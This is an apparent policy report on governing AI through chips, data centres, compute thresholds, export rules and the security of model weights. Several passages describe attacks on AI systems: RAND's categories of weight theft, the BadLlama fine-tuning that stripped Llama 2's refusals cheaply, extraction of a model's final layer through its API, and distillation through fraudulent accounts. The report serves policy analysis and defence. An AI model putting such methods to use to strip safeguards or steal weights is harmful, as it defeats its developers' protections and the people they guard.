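Many proposals for governing AI borrow from nuclear policy. In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium, because both are long, expensive processes that turn a scarce input into something powerful, and outsiders may be able to monitor both. They add that the comparison is inexact. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

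Chipmaking is more concentrated than the production of nuclear goods, which makes it easier to control. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list, whereas some steps in chipmaking have only one company. But chips are harder to detect than nuclear material, because customs officers cannot find them with a radiation detector, and inspectors cannot use the physical properties that help them trace uranium. The largest difference is that anyone who obtains an AI model's weights can skip the training, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent.

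AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes three objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses. Second, none of AI's inputs is as easy to keep from others as fissile material, because smugglers move chips, China may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Third, AI's value rises gradually with performance, while even one old nuclear bomb changes a country's position.

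The objection is right that chips have general uses, which makes broad restrictions on them costly, but its claim about inputs needs qualification. AI Frontiers contrasts knowledge, which can be copied, with raw materials that are scarce and found in few places. Uranium ore turned out to be plentiful, however, and nuclear controls came to depend on an industrial process that more countries gradually mastered. Advanced chipmaking is also a hard industrial process, so China's progress resembles nuclear history more closely than the objection suggests.

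AI's value grows gradually with computing power, which can also count in favour of chip controls. If a country secretly obtains 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, nuclear controls have failed, even if they stopped everything else. A few thousand smuggled chips add only a little to a country's computing power, and newer chips soon make them obsolete. Chip controls can therefore let some chips through and still be useful. But they never reach a point where they have prevented what they were meant to prevent, and officials have to keep updating them.

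Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that nuclear weapons and advanced AI both need finite physical inputs, and that governments can restrict who has the chips to build the best models. They object that AI has nothing like the line between peaceful and military nuclear work, since the same model could help a chemist find a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent. The nuclear line is less sharp than they suggest, because the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. But inspectors can measure how far someone has enriched uranium, whereas they can't tell from a chip's specifications what the model running on it is for.

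Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that they often used the comparison for purposes that do not require the two technologies to be alike, such as borrowing concepts like deterrence, looking for mistakes to avoid, or citing early plans for international control of atomic energy to argue that bold ideas deserve consideration. Her sample contains only works that found the nuclear case worth studying, so it cannot show how well the comparison fits.

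Several of the works Hatz reviewed focus on chips because software is so hard to verify. One of them, by Mauricio Baker, argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors concentrated on hardware and governments prepared the methods in advance. Hatz also reports a warning that China has grounds to distrust a system in which the United States and its allies decide who gets chips. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy for a similar reason, seeing it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

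Inspectors could give AI chips serial numbers, record who owns them and visit the data centres that hold them, much as they account for uranium. But the comparison with uranium is a poor guide to how long control will last, because chips improve every year and the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling.

### Rating on the six properties

| Property | AI chips | EUV machines |
|---|---|---|
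| Necessary | High for training the most capable models, lower for running them | Medium: immersion machines can make AI chips at higher cost |
| Detectable | Low for single chips, high for large groups in use | High: few exist, and ASML maintains them |
| Excludable | Medium: most buyers obey, but smugglers supply others | High so far |
| Measurable | High for arithmetic, but one score can miss memory | High: easy to count |
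| Concentrated | High, though Huawei is growing | High: one maker |
| Separable | Medium: rules can spare phones and games consoles, but most AI uses are civilian | Low: the same machines print chips for phones |

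## Data centres and large training runs

A single AI chip is small enough to smuggle in a suitcase, but a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips in constant communication, along with a building, a power supply and cooling. This makes the data centre a possible control point of its own. Its operator also keeps the chips and can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a chip seller has little control over chips it has shipped. Several laws now require developers to report on models that took a great deal of computing to train. Since November 2026, an American rule has also controlled who may rent large numbers of chips abroad.

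### What makes a data centre visible

An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the servers, network and cooling brings the total to about 1.4 kilowatts, slightly more than an average American home uses. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts. Nearly all that electricity turns into heat, so the site needs rows of cooling equipment as well as a substation, high-voltage lines or its own generators, all of which show up on satellite images. Construction usually takes a year or more and can be traced through permits, grid applications and contractors.

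Epoch AI, a research group, uses satellite images and public documents to estimate the power of the largest data centres, partly by measuring the cooling units outside the buildings. In late 2025 it expected several American sites to reach 1,000 megawatts, the output of a large nuclear reactor, during 2026. In September 2026 it ranked Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts.

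Outsiders can sometimes see more than the owner has disclosed. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, published aerial thermal images of xAI's first Memphis site. The images showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the company had applied for permits for only 15.

None of these owners was trying to hide a data centre. A government that wanted to hide one could put the chips in an existing factory or underground and release the heat into a river. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says that electricity records and infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres, but that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. A hidden site of 140 megawatts would still be much easier to find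 than a small centrifuge plant.

Inspectors can learn far more if the operator cooperates. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and memory activity, with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their training.

### How much computing a training run needs

The computing that goes into a training run is

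$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. It is often around 40 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 100,000 of them at 40 percent do 3.96 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a figure used in several laws, takes 2.53 million seconds, or 29 days.

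The table repeats the calculation for smaller groups of chips. The last row shows the smallest group of H100s that exceeds the limit in the November 2026 rule.

| H100 chips | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Power | Electricity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts | 98 gigawatt-hours |
| 10,000 | 293 days | 14 megawatts | 98 gigawatt-hours |
| 758 | 10.6 years | 1.1 megawatts | 98 gigawatt-hours |

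A developer can make a training run less conspicuous by using fewer chips for longer. A site with 10,000 chips would draw about 14 megawatts, as many factories and ordinary data centres do, so it would not stand out. But the run would take ten months, and competitors would have advanced by then. A 946-megawatt site filled with H100s could finish the same run in just over four days, and newer chips do more work per watt.

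The results depend on the assumptions. At 30 percent utilisation, 100,000 chips need 39 days instead of 29. Training with 8-bit numbers can nearly halve the time.

### Compute thresholds in law

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s, and a cluster at the limit could complete a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run in about a month. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks it still showed that governments can administer this kind of reporting, though nobody learned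 how accurate reports would be from a developer who wanted to cheat.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this poses "systemic risk", and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Epoch had counted more than 30 models above this level by June 2025. The Act lets officials change the threshold but has no formula for updating it, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10<sup>26</sup>.

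California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, including any later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

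These laws use compute to determine which developers must disclose information, and none of them forbids a training run because of its size. They also rely on developers to report honestly. According to Ansari, neither the European nor the American federal rules included an independent way to check the reported figures. Inspectors of uranium plants, by contrast, can take their own samples.

### The American remote-access rule

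In October 2023 the United States began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. The rule did not specify whether this covered Chinese companies that rented time on chips abroad. Data centres in Southeast Asia took on many such customers, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

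The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh. These projections depend on the accuracy of estimates of how many chips China has at home, including smuggled ones. Even a much smaller share would be a large gap in controls meant to limit China's access to computing power.

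On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to close the gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. TPP is the chip rules' measure of processing power.

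Several details determine how far the requirement reaches:

- Data centres that pool their work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot escape the limit by dividing the chips among buildings.
- The rule also covers chips that a data centre already has. If the operator starts to provide more than 12 million TPP to the listed companies, it needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips.
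- Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.
- Officials decide each application case by case.
- Systems that only recommend products or content to users, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt if the supplier reports them.

The limit is low by the standards of the largest developers. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s exceed it. Dividing 12 million TPP by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>. At 40 percent utilisation, a year's work comes to

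$$7.5\times10^{17} \times 0.4 \times 3.154\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 9.5\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is just under the European threshold and about a tenth of the Californian one. It is still enough for a good model. DeepSeek reported that training V3, one of the best open-weight models of 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same processor as the H100. A customer with 758 of them could do that in about five months.

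The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because American officials see a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Recipients with their headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports listing the parties, product, quantity and TPP. With these five, exports to about 45 countries now need licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Exports to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, but with a presumption of approval.

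BIS used the same rule to tighten checks on factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers. It also formally repealed the January 2025 framework of chip limits for most of the world, which also controlled exports of model weights. That framework would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit.

### What cloud companies have to know about their customers

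A DNA company can read the sequence it is about to make, but a cloud company usually cannot see what a customer is training. The new rule therefore relies on who the customer is and how much computing they rent.

Before it ships chips to a data centre, a supplier is supposed to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

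A data centre with 758 H100s draws about one megawatt, so nobody could identify it from the air. At this scale, these checks matter more than satellites. BIS's guidance of May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 7,000 H100s.

Cloud providers already record each customer's chip-hours for billing, so they can measure use without reading anyone's code. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that providers add up these hours and raise a warning when a customer reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation, so a provider could question the customer at 7 million, a tenth of that total.

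A customer can get around this by dividing its business among several providers. A Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, none of which would see more than its own share. It could use the chips to run finished models or do separate experiments, though one large training run would be harder. It could also rent through a front company with no visible Chinese owner. The unresolved Megaspeed investigation suggests that finding out who is behind a customer can take a long time.

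National Law Review notes that the rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips are not exported. American investigators could obtain their operators' records much more easily than a foreign operator's. But the gap is odd, given that the 2023 order directed officials to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers.

### Early objections to the rule

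Lawyers doubt that BIS has the power to enforce all of the rule. BIS's authority comes from a law about exporting goods, software and technology, and BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was none of these. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had lobbied for a new statute, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed one. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS can answer that its existing powers cover the rule, because the rule regulates chips and changes in their use. That argument is strongest for new shipments and weakest for a foreign data centre that bought its chips years ago and only sells a service.

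BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing remotely. It has asked companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deployments contestable. The claims could still frighten operators into dropping Chinese customers before any court rules on them.

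WilmerHale considers the 12 million TPP limit notably low. The criticism is fair for Chinese customers that rent a few hundred chips to run an office assistant. A higher limit would exempt them, but it would also let a listed company train a stronger model without a licence.

The rule's origin also drew criticism. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (*US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026) that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Legal 500 lists basic unanswered questions, including how officials will judge applications and what happens to a data centre that applies but gets no licence within 90 days.

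Some of the harm from the controls falls on countries whose cooperation they depend on. On 17 November, shares in two Malaysian data-centre firms, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, each fell by nearly 20 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit of data-centre investment since 2021. Singapore began talks with American officials about how legitimate companies could keep their access. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Operators that lose Chinese customers may also have a reason to buy Huawei's chips, if Huawei eventually has enough to sell abroad.

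### Better algorithms

Every limit on computing power weakens as developers learn to get better results with less of it. Estimates of how fast this happens differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, found that among models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, a factor of nearly three a year. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI, looked at how much computing later models needed to match earlier ones on tests of ability. He suggested in late 2025 that this amount might be falling by a factor of as much as 60 a year. His estimate includes gains from better data, from training after the main run and from imitating stronger models, and it is based on fewer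 models and a shorter period than the 2024 study.

The difference matters a great deal for the new rule. Suppose a model takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls threefold each year, a customer with 12 million TPP could start training one in a little over two years and finish within a year of starting. If it falls sixtyfold each year, the customer could start in about seven months.

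In a 2023 paper, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that more efficient algorithms let more people reach a given ability, but also let the developers with the most computing power go further, so those developers usually discover new abilities first. This supports watching the largest sites, because governments would learn of a dangerous ability while few developers had it. It is less reassuring if the aim is to stop the ability from ever spreading. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous even if better models existed, although society might have used the delay to prepare defences.

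Fixed legal thresholds also become outdated, much as the MTOPS limits on supercomputers did. As spending grows, more models exceed 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including many that are no longer remarkable, while efficient models below the threshold catch up with older ones above it. Raising the threshold would exclude the unremarkable models but still miss the efficient ones.

### Training spread over many sites

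Developers keep chips in one place because the chips have to exchange a lot of data. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different text, and after every step all the groups combine their corrections to the weights. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, each group's corrections come to two terabytes. If the groups were split between two sites and a step took ten seconds, the connection between the sites would have to carry at least 1.6 trillion bits a second.

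Researchers have found ways for chips to exchange data less often during training. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips trains on its own for up to 500 steps before it combines results with the others. In tests on small language models, it worked about as well as ordinary training. In the example above, it would cut the required connection speed to 3.2 billion bits a second, which a business can buy from an internet provider.

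In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. Training takes about six operations per weight for each piece of text, and the model was trained on a trillion pieces, so the run used about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or about 1/1,700 of 10<sup>26</sup>. Nobody has publicly shown that training over the ordinary internet works as well at the largest scale.

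Training across a few very large sites is more practical. Epoch concluded in 2025 that a developer could spread a 10,000-megawatt training run over about two dozen sites with fast private connections. The developer would no longer need to find all that electricity in one place, but each site would still draw about 400 megawatts and be easy to see.

A developer that wanted to hide a large training run would need to spread it across many small sites. A hundred buildings with 1,000 H100s each would draw 1.4 megawatts per building and could pass for ordinary offices or workshops with server rooms. The developer would still have to obtain 100,000 chips, and an employee might talk or a neighbour complain at any of the hundred sites. Distributed training therefore most reduces the usefulness of satellite monitoring and of any single cloud company's customer records, but records of chip sales would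 still show that someone had bought the hardware.

### Computing outside the main training run

Legal thresholds are mostly based on the computing used to make a model, but developers increasingly improve models in other ways. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques such as fine-tuning a finished model or giving it tools. Most improved test results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. They usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

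Later methods use much more computing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much computing for this stage as for the original training. A model can also do better on a hard problem if it works for longer, or if many copies try the problem at once. This extra computing doesn't change the weights or add to the model's training total.

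Running copies of a model and running experiments are both easier to spread across sites than a large training run. Copies working on separate problems hardly need to communicate, so they can run in different buildings or countries. Experiments can also run separately from one another. Epoch estimated that most of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work, rather than on the final training runs of models it released.

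Regulators can respond by counting more of the work, as California's rule does by including reinforcement learning, or by measuring capacity instead of training runs. The November 2026 rule measures capacity, and 12 million TPP is the same whether a customer uses it to train a model or to run one. The rule therefore also covers many customers who will never train anything.

These methods still give an advantage to whoever has the most chips, because reinforcement learning and running many copies of a model both use computing power. The best evidence is that leading developers keep building larger sites despite the savings. But some improvements to a model that somebody else trained take little computing power and don't need a large site.

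### Rating on the six properties

The ratings separate the largest sites, which anyone can see, from the small clusters that the November 2026 rule tries to reach.

| Property | Large sites, about 100,000 chips | Small or rented clusters, about 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | High for training the most capable new models, lower for matching older ones | Medium: enough to run models or match older ones |
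| Detectable | High from outside, unless a state works hard to hide one | Low from outside, medium through cloud companies' records |
| Excludable | High for renters, low for a state that owns the site | Medium: a refused customer can try another provider |
| Measurable | High for capacity, medium for what the chips are doing | High for the provider, low for anyone else |
| Concentrated | High: few companies can afford one | Low: many providers in many countries |
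| Separable | Medium: most work is civilian, but few customers need so much | Low: ordinary businesses rent clusters of this size |

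## Model weights: theft, open release and imitation

After chips and data centres, the remaining possible control point in AI is a model's weights. A developer that keeps the weights private stores them on only a few servers, but they are as easy to copy as any other software. Outsiders can steal them, download them if the developer publishes them, or train their own model to imitate the original.

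### Why developers guard the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that period cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief pays only the running cost, and can also run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

A model's weights are easier to guard than its design or training data. Many employees use the weights, but few need to read the whole file, so a company can require employees to run the model through software that doesn't let them copy the weights.

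A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries a billion bits a second would move it in a little over two hours. A pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes. A thief might halve the model's size by rounding each weight to half a byte, with some loss of quality.

A terabyte is still far larger than an encryption program such as PGP, and a company that monitors its network might notice a transfer of that size. RAND expected models to grow a good deal, which would make theft easier to detect, though drives and networks also improve.

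### RAND's security levels

RAND defines five security levels, each by the attackers it should be able to stop. About 30 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies, helped RAND draw up the measures for each level.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
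| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that limits copying, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output speed, four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, eight layers |

RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories:

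- running unauthorised code, usually by exploiting a software flaw
- using stolen or guessed passwords and other credentials
- breaking the system that checks credentials
- going around that system, for example by finding a less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI, including imitation through a model's answers
- reaching isolated networks, or picking up signals that equipment gives off
- gaining physical access, from planting a device to an armed break-in
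- compromising a supplier
- bribing, blackmailing or planting employees

Strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to an employee who copies them onto a drive. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond criminals but within reach of strong state agencies, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them.

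The experts agreed on most of the measures for the lowest two levels and disagreed about the highest. Some thought level three would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. Levels four and five are therefore informed estimates of what would work, and nobody has tested them against the attackers they are meant to stop.

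### How secure the leading companies are

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached level three. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state-backed hackers. Anthropic also said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. Anthropic therefore accepts the main point, although the exact rating is unverified.

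In response to the report, Anthropic said defending against states needed more investment and cooperation with government. OpenAI said model security was a main priority and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools (ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026)).

Few thefts of weights are publicly known. In 2024 RAND knew of one, or arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online, about a week after Meta had begun giving it to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Both developers had already given the weights to outsiders, so these leaks don't show how well a company can protect weights it keeps to itself.

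Other breaches have exposed less than the weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Few thefts are known, but this is only weak evidence of security, because a thief leaves the original file in place and the victim may never notice. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

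### What level five would require

In 2024 RAND said that nobody could yet achieve level five. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what a company would have to start building now to reach it by 2028 or 2029. A nonprofit task force wrote the draft, published in March, with advice from security staff at leading AI companies. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

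The draft would put the company's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections, in buildings shielded against radio signals and without ordinary windows. Nobody could enter alone, and employees would undergo several levels of vetting. The weights would stay in still more isolated areas, called weight enclaves, where only tested and digitally signed programs could run, so programmers could not try out new code there directly.

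Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave an enclave, so that even a thief who defeated every other defence would need too long to get the weights out. At 100,000 bits a second, for example, a one-terabyte model would take about two and a half years to transfer. The same connection could carry roughly 2,000 words of text a second, which is enough for many research results.

The limit works less well for a model that serves the public. If 100,000 users each receive ten words a second, at six bytes a word, the outgoing text reaches a terabyte in less than two days. A thief might hide the weights in that traffic. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits; some called them extremely useful, while others said they were ineffective and would badly harm legitimate use. The network in the 2026 draft is for developing models and using them inside the company. Its main intended user is a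 developer whose AI does much of its own research, and so is very valuable even without customers.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a separate design for protecting finished models while they run. The design divides the system into strictly isolated parts and uses hardware that lets data travel in only one direction.

Much of the burden of level five would be slower work. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and large transfers between enclaves would have to be made on encrypted drives, which may rule out training spread over several sites. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this and are looking for alternatives. Companies would also have to persuade chipmakers to add protections. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, can isolate their memory, but they rely on another processor to do it and are not designed to stop physical attacks.

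*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies will underinvest in security because each extra layer costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to society. It also says that security level five needs powers only a government has, such as counterintelligence against foreign agents. Nevo therefore proposes a national programme in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that alone accepts the delays from stronger security may fall behind its rivals.

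### The American control on exporting weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, added model weights to the American export control list as entry 4E091. The entry covered the weights of closed models, which developers keep private, if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It was part of a framework that also limited chip exports to most of the world, and BIS never enforced that framework.

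Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, lists the main exemptions. Weights that a developer had published were not controlled, whatever their training compute. The weights of a closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one were also not controlled. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could send controlled weights abroad without a licence, except to countries under arms embargoes. Storing the weights abroad came with strict security conditions.

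The second exemption resembles what Goodman and colleagues had recommended for supercomputers, which was to stop controlling anything no better than what a foreign buyer could already get. The limit would have risen as open models improved, without officials having to revise it. But any company, including a Chinese one, could have freed weaker American models from control by releasing a strong enough open model.

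Weights can leave a country without going through customs, so enforcement would have depended on the few companies that had them. Those companies already had a commercial reason to keep their weights secret. The control would have added a legal duty and some security rules, but its licensing requirement would not have deterred a foreign intelligence agency intent on stealing the weights.

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, according to GAO. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it planned to withdraw the rule (Pillsbury), and the head of BIS told his officials not to enforce it (Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). Entry 4E091 remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until the remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed it, along with a related provision covering some weights produced abroad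 (Holland & Knight). Since American companies never had to comply with the control, it provides no evidence of how well one would work.

### Open release

A developer cannot take back weights it has published, just as Zimmermann could not recall PGP, because other websites can host the file after the developer deletes it. If a government tried to restrict publication, American courts might have to decide whether weights have any of the legal protection that some judges gave source code.

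Publishing the weights also removes most of the developer's safeguards. A model usually learns to refuse dangerous requests in a short final stage of training, and anyone with the weights can train it again. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues reported that they had removed the refusals from a 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities.

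Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can give longer-lasting protection. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology before training their models. The models still performed poorly on that subject after retraining on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could use dangerous information supplied in the question, and an attacker with more data might get further. The researchers also tested the method only on fairly small models.

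Open models have usually been somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models had reached the same benchmark scores 5 to 22 months after closed ones. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average lag at about three months. The estimates are not directly comparable, because they use different tests and periods. Both count from a closed model's public release, so they leave out the months its developer may have been using it before then. Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap again in July 2026.

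The lag between closed and open models roughly shows how long a control on closed weights can keep an ability scarce. If open models catch up in three months, perfect security for a closed model delays the spread of its abilities by about three months. The delay can be longer for abilities that general tests measure poorly, such as carrying out a long cyberattack.

People who want to restrict open release stress that it is irreversible. If a hosted model turns out to help people make weapons, the company can change it the same day, but it cannot change copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Supporters of restriction therefore favour waiting until a model has been in restricted use for some time, or never releasing the most dangerous ones.

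Opponents answer that open weights let independent researchers study a model closely, let customers keep confidential data on their own machines, and prevent a few companies from controlling access. They also ask how much a given model adds to what people can already find online or do with existing models. In July 2024 the NTIA, an American government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. In August 2026, as Meta released a new open-weight model, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg urged the United States to lower its barriers for open models.

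A strong objection to restrictions by one country is that people can get models from abroad, as they could with encryption. Moonshot and other Chinese companies release some of the strongest open models, and an American ban would not stop anyone from downloading them. But a ban would matter if an American company planned to publish a model well ahead of any foreign one. The case for restriction is therefore strongest when a model is clearly more dangerous than what is already available and unlikely to have an open rival soon. Before release, a developer can at least partly test how dangerous the model is, but can only guess whether an open rival will soon appear.

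### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, collects its answers and trains a second model to produce similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A developer can also distill a competitor's model without access to its weights, because the competitor sells the model's answers.

Outsiders can also recover some of a model's actual weights from its answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using information the service provided about word probabilities. That layer was a small part of each model, and OpenAI changed its service after they reported the problem. Distillation instead produces a model that behaves similarly but has different weights, so a developer cannot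 prove distillation by comparing weight files.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The American government issued an advisory on distillation in September 2026. China has denied the accusations.

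Anthropic competes with the three companies and has supported tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in showing that their success depends on American models. Only Anthropic can see its records. Even if its figures are right, they count requests and don't measure how much the Chinese models improved.

Experiments suggest that the benefit of imitation varies widely. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often scored the imitations as highly as ChatGPT, but tests showed that the models had mainly learned its confident style. They had gained little factual knowledge and improved little on tasks that the training answers did not cover.

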